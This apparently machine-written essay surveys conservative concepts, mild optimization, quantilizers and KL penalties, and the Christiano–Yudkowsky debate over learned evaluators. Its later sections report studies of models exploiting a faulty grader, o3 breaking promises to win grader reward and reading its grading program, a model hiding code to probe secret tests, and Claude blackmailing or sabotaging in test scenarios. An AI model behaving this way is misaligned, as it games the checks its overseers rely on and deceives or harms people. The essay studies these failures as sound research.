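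Suppose b gives ordinary burritos with normal radiation a total probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and burritos with nanomachines and high radiation a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. If F contains only the ordinary burritos, it has 200 bits of unnaturalness, and if it contains both kinds, it has about 60. Some fall is inevitable because adding options to F raises the chance that a random burrito is feasible. It is more worrying that b|F now makes burritos with nanomachines 2¹⁴⁰ times as likely as ordinary ones, so the system would almost always print them even though it could still print ordinary burritos.

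A strict limit would prevent this. If the designers allowed at most 20 bits, the system would refuse to print anything from either feasible set. To get past that limit, the nanomachine burritos would need a probability of about one in a million under b. In a comment, Taylor raised a similar objection, asking whether burritos with nanomachines would be very unnatural, since natural burritos contain none. Armstrong agreed that they would be "pretty unnatural", but said that b did not rule them out, because some examples contained metal. b did rule out all normal burritos, because every example had the same level of radioactivity. Armstrong added that maybe he should have chosen a better example.

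Armstrong's general argument also works without gamma rays. Suppose the flour in all the training burritos came from one mill, which left a trace of an unusual mineral, and the mill then closes. Ordinary cooking can't reproduce the trace, but a system with advanced chemistry can. Taylor's measure was meant to detect unwanted optimization that a system had put into a burrito, but here such optimization is the only way to get a low score.

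Whether this happens depends on how b models a feature that all the examples share. Suppose b describes the carbon-14 level with a bell curve fitted to the examples, and normal burritos are 20 standard deviations below the average. This feature alone gives them nearly 300 bits of unnaturalness, and a system might well find some exotic burrito that scores better. A learner that expects patterns to have exceptions would penalize normal burritos much less. If 1,000 burritos in a row have had high radiation, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next one will not, or about 10 bits. Nanomachines would surely add more unnaturalness than that, since nothing in the examples suggests how to build one, so the system would go on making normal burritos. Taylor's hypercomputer would probably behave more like this learner, but a real system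 could easily have a model like the bell curve.

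## Conservative concepts and mild optimization

A flaw in a learned concept does harm only if a system finds it, so designers could also try to make the system search less intensively. The 2016 agenda calls this mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal until it is achieved well enough, without searching for ever better or more certain solutions. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system that paints one car pink when asked, and then stops.

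Taylor and colleagues observed that many systems of their time were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder. Game designers sometimes impose such limits on purpose, for instance by restricting how many moves ahead a chess program looks, because a challenging but enjoyable opponent is hard to specify. But a system with too little computing power will also fail at difficult tasks. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that try as hard as necessary and no harder, and they noted that nobody yet knew how to measure how hard a system is optimizing.

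### Why a threshold does not make a system mild

A system that maximizes its expected score may keep working even when given a goal it can finish. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one good screwdriver exists and 0 otherwise. The system can't be certain that a screwdriver is good, so suppose each one it makes has an independent 99% chance. One screwdriver gives a 99% chance of success, two give 99.99%, and three give 99.9999%. The chance never reaches 100%, so the system always gains a little by making another. In Arbital's version, a system turns all the matter it can reach into pink cars because this slightly raises the probability that at least one car is pink.

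The designers could instead tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. The rule allows a plan to make one screwdriver, but it doesn't exclude a plan to make a million. Bostrom had suggested satisficing and acknowledged this flaw. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and that plan may well pass.

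### Limiting what counts as success, and limiting the search

A conservative concept limits what counts as success, while mild optimization limits how hard the system searches among the things that count. A system with one may therefore still need the other.

Suppose a system searches very little, but its concept of a screwdriver has no lower limit on size. If it considers designs starting with the cheapest and stops at the first one that fits the concept, it will stop almost at once, at a tiny screwdriver. Finding this edge case takes so little search that searching less doesn't avoid it.

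On Arbital, Yudkowsky warned that even a simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous instances, and that a system optimizing strongly enough would seek them out. For example, a concept might accept a screwdriver if each of ten measurements is within two standard deviations of its average. If the measurements vary independently, this excludes more than a third of ordinary screwdrivers, so the concept is fairly strict. But if reducing any of the measurements makes a screwdriver cheaper, the cheapest accepted screwdriver has all ten at their lower limits. Fewer than one ordinary screwdriver in 10¹⁶ would be that extreme in all ten. The cheapest one would have a thin handle, a narrow blade and soft steel, and might break the first time somebody used it.

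Yudkowsky suggested a stricter definition of conservatism to catch such cases. It would treat an instance as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it were the only one inside the ordinary boundary with a special property the search was aiming for. The screwdriver with ten minimum values is the only accepted one with the lowest possible cost, so the definition would exclude it.

He also saw that this might create a self-reference problem, because any event the AI plans is special in that the AI planned it. An ordinary 20-centimetre screwdriver would be the only one with the property "the screwdriver this system has decided to make". Even if the definition ignored that property, a maximizer would eventually have nothing left to make. Once the cheapest design is excluded, the second cheapest becomes the cheapest one left, and the same argument excludes it and each design after it.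 The difficulty comes from looking for a single best option, so a system that chose at random among many good ones might avoid it.

### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed such a system in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. A 1% quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution γ, which gives each option a probability. The options might be human actions, for example, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
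2. Rank the options by expected utility.
3. Keep the best options that together have 1% of the probability under γ.
4. Pick one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as under γ.

Given a program that generates options from γ, a system can approximate this by generating 10,000 options, keeping the best 100 and picking one of them at random. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post about Taylor's paper, describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer.

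Each option in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was under γ, and every other option gets probability zero. A 1% quantilizer therefore has at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of unnaturalness by Taylor's measure. The bound in the burrito example then implies that its expected cost is at most 100 times that of γ, whatever the cost function.

MIRI reported that quantilizing is the best strategy that satisfies this bound. The bound must hold even for a cost function that is zero for every option except one, so the system can't make any single option more than 100 times as likely as it is under γ. The most it can do is raise the highest-ranked options to that limit until it runs out of probability, which happens at the end of the top 1%.

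A simpler method, common with language models, is to generate 100 options and take the best. This also makes no option more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw, because an option can win only if it appears among the 100. This close relative of the quantilizer is easy to build for any task where a system can generate and score complete options, although the wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer itself as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

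### Four ways to make a cheap screwdriver

Suppose the lengths of the screwdrivers in a training set follow a bell curve with an average of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. Shorter screwdrivers are cheaper, and the system's utility depends only on cost. The screwdriver it selects depends on both its concept of a screwdriver and its method of choosing.

| System | Length of the screwdriver |
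|---|---|
| Maximizer with a loose concept | As short as the system can make it |
| Maximizer confined to 12–28 cm | Exactly 12 cm |
| 1% quantilizer, base distribution uniform from 0 to 40 cm | Random, under 0.4 cm |
| 1% quantilizer, base distribution matching the training set | Random, under about 10.7 cm |

The 0.4 centimetres is 1% of 40. In a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than about 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the other quantilizer's limit is 20 − 2.33 × 4, or about 10.7 centimetres. Its screwdrivers average about 9.3 centimetres in length.

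The quantilizer with the uniform distribution is a mild optimizer by Taylor's definition, but its screwdrivers are useless. It has 6.6 bits of unnaturalness relative to the uniform distribution and almost 23 bits relative to the training set, because screwdrivers under 0.4 centimetres are so rare there.

The quantilizer based on the training set does much better, but it still makes shorter screwdrivers than the maximizer confined to 12–28 centimetres, and about one in seven is under 8 centimetres. The conservative concept works better for length alone, but the quantilizer has the advantage when the designers have forgotten to restrict something else. Suppose the concept restricts only length, and one ordinary screwdriver in a million has a blade made of a cheaper steel that shatters. The confined maximizer will always make a 12-centimetre screwdriver with this steel. If γ describes the steel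 as well as the length, the quantilizer will use it in at most one in 10,000 screwdrivers.

A system can also combine a conservative concept with a quantilizer. If the designers use the concept to remove all lengths outside 12–28 centimetres from γ, a 1% quantilizer makes screwdrivers between 12 and about 12.6 centimetres long, and at most about one in 9,500 has a blade that shatters. The quantilizer limits the damage from shattering blades, a problem the designers missed.

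### What the base distribution has to supply

The two quantilizers follow the same rule and differ only in their base distribution, γ. A quantilizer is therefore safe only if γ already encodes what is ordinary, which is most of what a conservative concept was supposed to provide. Mild optimization can limit how far a system departs from ordinary screwdrivers, but it doesn't specify which screwdrivers are ordinary.

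Taylor and colleagues considered the choice of γ the main problem with quantilizers. A random option from γ must be safe, and a random option from the top 1% must be likely to complete the task. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a certain cancer, the quantilizer has to select from the top billionth of plans, and the bound then allows a billion times the expected cost of ordinary plans. Arbital raises a related concern that a quantilizer would tend not to achieve good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable to begin with.

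According to MIRI's summary, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Batches of burritos and butterfly effects caused the same difficulties for the unnaturalness measure.

A similar issue arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. Many methods keep the learned behaviour close to the recorded behaviour. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out that this doesn't make a system safe, since the recordings may include unsafe states. It proposes starting from behaviour that already stays within a safe set. This moves the problem earlier, because somebody must first know which states are safe.

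### Mild optimizers that build maximizers

A satisficer that can modify itself or build other systems might also turn itself into a maximizer or build one, since having a maximizer do the job is probably good enough by its own standard. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it can equally approve of building a maximizer. Maximizing could also arise within the satisficer's own reasoning, since at many points taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one.

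A quantilizer has some protection against this. If γ assigns a probability of one in a billion to the action "hand the decision to a maximizer", a 1% quantilizer will take that action with probability at most one in ten million, however useful the maximizer would be. This protection again depends on γ. If γ describes the actions of people who regularly delegate work to powerful AI systems, handing over a decision is an ordinary action, and the quantilizer may do it often.

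### Keeping a trained model close to a base model

Developers of language models face a practical version of the same problem. They first train a base model to predict human-written text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward, such as another model's estimate of how much people would like an answer. The reward is imperfect, so they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the base model to produce each of the trained model's outputs.

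*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the ideal result of such training:

p(x) = (1/Z) × π(x) × exp(R(x)/β),

where π(x) is the base model's probability of output x, R(x) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every option in the top 1% by the same number, while this formula multiplies the probability of each output by a number that keeps growing with its reward.

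If the reward in the screwdriver example falls by 1 for each extra centimetre and β is 2, the formula moves the whole bell curve down by 8 centimetres, to an average of 12. Only screwdrivers shorter than 16 centimetres, about 16% of the ordinary ones, become more likely. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training has the same kind of cut-off when rewards follow a bell curve, raising the probability of only the top 23% of outputs when β is 0.1 and the top 1% when β is 0.001.

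The KL divergence here is about 2.9 bits (2 nats), less than the quantilizer's 6.6 bits, yet about 2.3% of the screwdrivers are now under 4 centimetres, compared with about 0.3% for the 1% quantilizer based on the training set. As with the poisoned burrito, a limit on the average does little to prevent rare, extreme objects.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough, a model trained with a KL penalty can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose the base model produces outputs that the reward overrates by a million points with probability 10⁻¹². A trained model that produces one of these in every thousand answers gains 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.02 nats. The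 other 999 answers are no better than before. A 1% quantilizer would produce such an output at most once in ten billion answers. When Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of some existing reward models, they appeared to be light-tailed, in which case weakening the penalty can make a model more useful. They warned that the errors in future sources of reward might be heavy-tailed.

The base model can also be a poor guide to what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied an agent that has to stay close to a model trained to imitate trusted people. Training ensures that the model gives a reasonable probability to whatever those people do, but not that it gives almost none to what they would never do.

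The argument concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Some simple events have never happened, such as all the traffic lights in a city turning blue. For every program that describes how people behave, another makes the same predictions until the lights turn blue and then does whatever maximizes the reward. No training data can separate the two, because the lights have never been blue. If the extra instructions take 300 bits, the imitator must give the second program at least 2⁻³⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for blue lights and then maximize its reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays at about 300 bits. Over a million actions, this averages only 0.0003 bits per action.

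More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A quantilizer whose γ is a learned imitator has the same weakness, because γ assigns some probability to behaviour that no person would show.

Cohen and colleagues then tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student, and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Agents with a total budget of 20 nats per conversation learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Switching to silence used up much of the budget, but staying silent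 afterwards used very little of it. With a budget of 10 nats, the agents fell silent only some of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt a behaviour that the base model shows in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent was therefore probably much further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test whether the best-rewarded behaviour is usually simple, which the theory also depends on.

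The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help the rest of the time. As long as the true model of the people is in the set, staying close to the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. This is much like accepting only unambiguous cases of a concept, which also depends on the truth being among the hypotheses. Nobody yet knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

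More recent experiments show that an ordinary KL penalty can stop cheating but may also prevent useful learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted any answer containing its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The original model never exploited this flaw, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it did so in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Adding a KL penalty reduced that rate to zero, but training then raised the share of problems the model solved by at most about 3 percentage points.

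Zhao and colleagues got a better result by applying the penalty only to the model's answers without special instructions, while training it on the task under a different prompt. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2%, and the model's solve rate was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the original's under three of the four prompts. The gains are uncertain, since results varied by several points between runs. But they suggest that it matters where a system must stay close to its base, just as it mattered which features of a screwdriver had to match the examples.

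The exploit in that experiment was easy to suppress because the base model never used it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance from the base can't settle whether a system is safe, because a small change may be enough to concentrate its output on a nearby exploit. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to use vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. That vocabulary is presumably common in ordinary text, so a rule against unusual output might not exclude it.

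Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers, because it slows training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a replacement that doesn't require staying close to the base model. Their method steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the model would greatly change its reward, because they expect the reward to be less accurate there. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments with learned rewards, rule-based rewards and AI judges. However, they did not show that it keeps a model out of regions where the reward is flat but wrong, such as the region created by a loose concept that gives every tiny screwdriver the same high score.

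## Whether the problem should be left to the learning system

Designers add narrow boundaries, base distributions and penalties to a learning system because they don't trust it to stay near ordinary cases on its own. Paul Christiano doubted that conservative concepts needed any such addition. On 19 March 2016, four days after Yudkowsky posted his list of open problems on Arbital, Christiano (2016) argued there that a system with the right reward would work out for itself how to be careful.

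### Two ways to say what a burrito is

In his comment on the burrito problem, Christiano distinguished two situations. In the first, the designers supply examples and hope that the system extends the concept "burrito" to new objects as they intended. In the second, they have an evaluator, which is a process they can run, and they define a burrito as whatever the evaluator would accept given enough time. They then only have to hope that the system doesn't make mistakes.

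He felt "hopeless" about relying on the concept to generalize as intended. With an evaluator, he thought that conservative concepts needed no explicit work, except to help people understand how the learner behaves. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. The designers can build a good enough evaluator.
2. They reward the system when the evaluator accepts what it makes.
3. The system can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", which covers objects that the evaluator is almost certain to accept.
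4. Making such objects earns more reward than gambling on strange ones.
5. Training therefore leads the system to make them.

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted burrito and 0 for a rejected one. The system estimates a 99.9% chance that the evaluator will accept an ordinary bean burrito, and a 95% chance for a tortilla full of unfamiliar paste. The bean burrito has the higher expected reward (0.999 versus 0.95), so the system makes it without being told to stay close to its examples.

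A reward for saving money could reverse the choice. If the bean burrito costs 0.1 to make and the paste costs 0.02, the paste scores 0.93 and the bean burrito 0.899. The designers could respond by subtracting 100 for each rejected burrito, which makes the bean burrito worth about 0.8 and the paste about −4. The argument therefore requires a reward that penalizes a bad burrito far more than an expensive one.

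Christiano found some of Yudkowsky's worries more convincing than others. He called Yudkowsky's optimism about generalizing from examples defensible, though he disagreed with it. He also accepted the concern about building a good enough evaluator, which he agreed would require solving several big research problems. He was least convinced that designers needed something like conservative concepts to prevent mistakes, because he thought there was a strong case for leaving this to the learning algorithm. He acknowledged that techniques for identifying ambiguity might help.

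### Yudkowsky's objections to the evaluator

Yudkowsky asked whether it wasn't much simpler to generalize narrowly from sample burritos than to define an ideal criterion for burritos. He thought such a criterion would probably need an ideal advisor theory, a philosophical account of what people would judge if they knew more and could think longer. The criterion would have to cover every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He suspected he had misunderstood Christiano, because his best guess at Christiano's meaning resembled the claim that predicting a top professional's Go moves is easier than playing at that level. He thought that claim was clearly false, presumably because anyone who could predict the moves exactly could also play them.

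Christiano had asked for a process people can run, which could fall well short of ideal. A laboratory that tests each burrito for known poisons would be one example. But Yudkowsky also asked whether the argument assumed a machine that the system could not defeat, either by seizing the reward channel or by including poisons the machine's builders did not know of.

Unknown poisons are the best reason to want a conservative concept as well as an evaluator. Suppose the laboratory tests for 200 poisons, and a preservative contains a poison it does not test for. The laboratory accepts burritos with the preservative, so a system that learns to predict the laboratory's verdicts will classify them as definitely burritos. A conservative concept, drawn narrowly around good examples, would exclude them if none of the examples contained the preservative. The designers could instead tell the laboratory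 to reject any burrito with unusual ingredients, but this would put the conservative concept inside the evaluator, and they would still have to specify what counts as unusual.

### A judge with fifty times the resources

Christiano replied that the key question was how powerful the evaluator, which he now called the judge, had to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be tough to build, but he was much less worried if it only had to be modestly more powerful than the system making the burritos, because it would not have to examine every burrito. A judge that examines 1% of them can use 50 times as many resources as the producer on each one while increasing the total resources used by only half (0.01 × 50 = 0.5). Christiano thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain.

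Random checks can give the producer the right incentive, as long as it can't tell in advance which burritos the judge will examine, but they don't protect the people who eat the unexamined ones. If one burrito in 1,000 is poisonous, a batch of 100,000 contains about 100 poisonous burritos, and even a perfect judge that examines 1% of the batch will find only about one. Christiano also suggested that the judge evaluate the steps of a plan before the producer carries them out. But checking one dangerous step in 100 would leave the other 99 unchecked, and if each check took 50 times the resources the producer uses, checking every step would multiply the total resources needed by 51.

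Extra resources may also fail to give the judge the information it needs. For the cat pictures with encrypted messages in the 2016 agenda, fifty times the computing power would be little help without the key. Christiano acknowledged that a producer might deceive a judge that was smarter overall by thinking of a method the judge had not considered. He proposed letting the judge inspect the producer's computation and change the producer's training to make that computation easier to understand. He called this the biggest open problem for his approach. *Informed oversight*, a page on the same problem, explains that a judge who sees the producer's thought processes could use all the information the producer has, but would need to understand something about how the producer thinks.

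### Making the most probable burrito

In another comment on Arbital, Christiano suggested that even without an evaluator, the system should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object. He added that this approach, like Yudkowsky's, still depends on having a good distribution.

Yudkowsky doubted that this would always work. In one case he described, the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. A system that maximizes its confidence might remove every trace of staleness and then continue in the same direction, to something fresher than any real burrito.

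Suppose freshness runs from 0 to 100, the good examples lie between 60 and 80, and the stale ones lie below 40. The system gives 70% probability to the rule "anything above 50" and 30% to "anything from 50 to 90". An object at 100 then has a 70% chance of being a burrito, while an object at 75 is a burrito under either rule, so the system chooses the ordinary object. If it had considered only "anything above 50", it would have been certain that both were burritos. Yudkowsky accepted that weighing enough hypotheses might turn out to implement conservatism, but thought it might still be easier to build conservatism directly into systems that were only somewhat more capable than people.

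Christiano also asked why a system shouldn't learn to imitate the burritos people make, or the way people make them. He presumed that Yudkowsky preferred conservative concepts because they might be easier to achieve, but thought it more natural to look first for ways to make imitation work. He also objected that a conservative agent would be at a significant disadvantage to one without that restriction. If the two compete for the same users, people may choose the system that can design a new drug over one that keeps to familiar ones. Imitation can have a similar disadvantage when nobody has yet done the task. It is not automatically safe either, as Cohen and colleagues showed with the blue traffic lights.

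### Whether anyone could settle the dispute in time

Christiano's position on burritos followed from a broader one. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems on Arbital, he described a system that treats a request such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Users also care about side effects and dangerous methods, so a system that predicts their approval well should avoid both. Christiano wanted to turn nearly all the listed problems into parts of one learning problem before asking which parts were hard.

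He argued that working in this order makes the difficulty of a learning problem an empirical question. It also turns vague philosophical issues into precise technical ones, because they then correspond to earning a higher reward. Since future researchers would have better learning algorithms, he said, people in 2016 should concentrate on whatever learning couldn't solve. He also thought learned methods had a better record than hand-coded ones, and gave probabilistic reasoning as an example of something systems should learn for themselves.

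Yudkowsky worried that experiments might not settle the disagreement before the answer mattered. If simple systems learned a concept badly, Christiano could expect more capable ones to do better. If they learned it perfectly, Yudkowsky could object that the test cases were too similar to the training cases to show what a superhuman system would do in new situations. Yudkowsky also thought that designers needed to understand in general terms how a system works before relying on it, but he was willing to see people try both approaches in parallel.

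### What language models know about human values

By 2023, language models could answer many questions about what people want, although their developers had never written a definition of human values. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (5 October 2023) that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

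Barnett distinguished three achievements. An AI system can understand human values, meaning it can predict what people will judge good. People can have an explicit function that measures how good an outcome is, which they could in principle give to a system as its goal. And a system can actually care about that goal. Barnett's claim was about the explicit function. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and users could see its answers. He thought its successors might therefore serve as an adequate value function, which MIRI had described as hard to produce. He agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

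One of Barnett's examples was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda. Soares called a scene from the film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at such a task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting a complicated set of values into the system's preferences, rather than its predictions. He repeated this in May 2024, in a note added to his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, somebody asks a device to move their mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body into the air. He wrote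 in the note that the essay is about how complicated a superintelligence's goal would need to be, and that he never meant it as a claim about what a superintelligence could understand.

A commenter summed up Barnett's position as the claim that the complicated goal could now be described briefly, as code that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. A sceptic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, yet nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another commenter thought this a poor comparison because a stranger would know little about the decision and take far too long to consult about every step, whereas a language model that is part of the system already shares its knowledge.

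For conservative concepts, progress in language models mainly supports the step in Christiano's argument where a system learns "definitely a burrito", and makes his pessimism about generalizing from examples look too strong. Arbital's learner was trained on ten objects, so its simplest rule might well ignore poison. A language model has been trained on text about food, cooking and toxicology, and can recognize that ricin makes a burrito unsafe without an example of a poisoned one. Emma Borhanian's point about prime numbers also applies, because "safe to eat" is a short addition to a rule once the learner has the concept.

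Soares replied to Barnett that the hard part was finding concepts that remain good targets when a very capable system optimizes for them. He thought sensible answers to everyday dilemmas did not show that GPT-4 had such concepts. A system could construct something that looked good to people but was bad in a way they would miss. This is the old distinction between labelling objects and making them. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that it can label ordinary outcomes, but a system that searches for the outcome GPT-4 would rate highest may find one that GPT-4 rates too highly.

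One commenter on Barnett's post thought that language models would not help much with the concepts MIRI most wanted to use as goals, such as low impact and soft optimization (also called mild optimization). People don't have these values in everyday life, so the commenter expected the training data not to include them. Another pointed out that people do write about them. Both could be right, since a model can learn from MIRI's papers what a conservative concept is supposed to do, but can't learn an exact definition that the papers don't contain.

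Another argument in the discussion was that preferences might be harder to train than knowledge. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, which expose the error, but a system can be excellent at chemistry whatever it values. A critic replied that designers can make training penalize wrong behaviour just as it penalizes wrong predictions. The defence was that a system with an unrelated goal might behave well during training because it expects this to serve that goal, so training would not penalize it.

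### What reinforcement learning taught o3 to pursue

If two models behave identically in training, researchers have to change something to find out what each is pursuing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

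They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then worked on programming tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise they had made to be honest. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

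Højmark and colleagues included both authorities because changing only a model's beliefs about the grader would give ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. They used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve such a statement or recognize it as a test.

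The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
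| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version did what the grader rewarded in both cases. It usually kept its promise when the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. The 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not create the habit of breaking promises. The results for the earlier version are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

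The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run on 14 other sets of programming tasks, where the choices were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training that taught the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

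These results support the last step of Christiano's argument, that training leads a system to use what it knows to earn reward. He defines a burrito as whatever the evaluator would accept, so a system that pursues the evaluator's approval is pursuing burritos. This fails when the evaluator that people can run accepts something they don't want. The later version of o3 could presumably tell that breaking an explicit promise was dishonest, and it often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning, but it still did what the grader would reward. A system like this might know that a preservative was poisonous and still use it because the laboratory didn't test for it.

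The study also gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about attacks on the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 searched for and read the program that graded them in up to a third of runs on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by the testing organization METR, which found that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hid code in its early submissions to get information about secret tests. Neither model took control of its reward, but both tried to learn about the evaluator in ways unrelated to doing the task well.

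Adding more varied training tasks may not remove the habit. A system that predicts every grader correctly will score well on every task, so training can't penalize it for pursuing the score. The experiment shows that researchers can test part of the 2016 disagreement on existing models, which Yudkowsky had feared might be impossible. But the results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and a laboratory can't implant false beliefs for every situation a system will meet.

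### Teaching reasons along with examples

Anthropic's researchers have had some success in getting models to act on what they know about good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined fictional situations in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did such things in 22% of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar opportunities, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

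The researchers then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations that closely resembled the test did not improve the model's results on a broader automated audit.

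A set of only 3 million tokens worked as well on the original test and better on the audit. In these examples, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The assistant never faces the dilemma itself. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, since the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution.

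This result is the best evidence for the approach that Christiano considered hopeless, in which designers give examples and hope for the intended generalization, because the model applied what it had learned from giving advice to cases where it had to act. The result is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's idea of showing a system good examples that happen to be free of problems. Examples of the right behaviour alone, even very similar ones, achieved little, and the improvement came from showing why the behaviour was right. People also had to choose what to teach, so they had not left the problem entirely to the learner.

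Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn the constitution without acting on it. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. However, the models did not fully adopt what they had learned, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

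Their work also bears on whether people can build a good enough evaluator. They got worse results when they selected the best examples using the scoring model from Anthropic's ordinary training than when they used a language model told simply to check that the assistant had behaved well. They thought the scoring model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these situations. A system trained to get high scores from it would have learned its mistakes.

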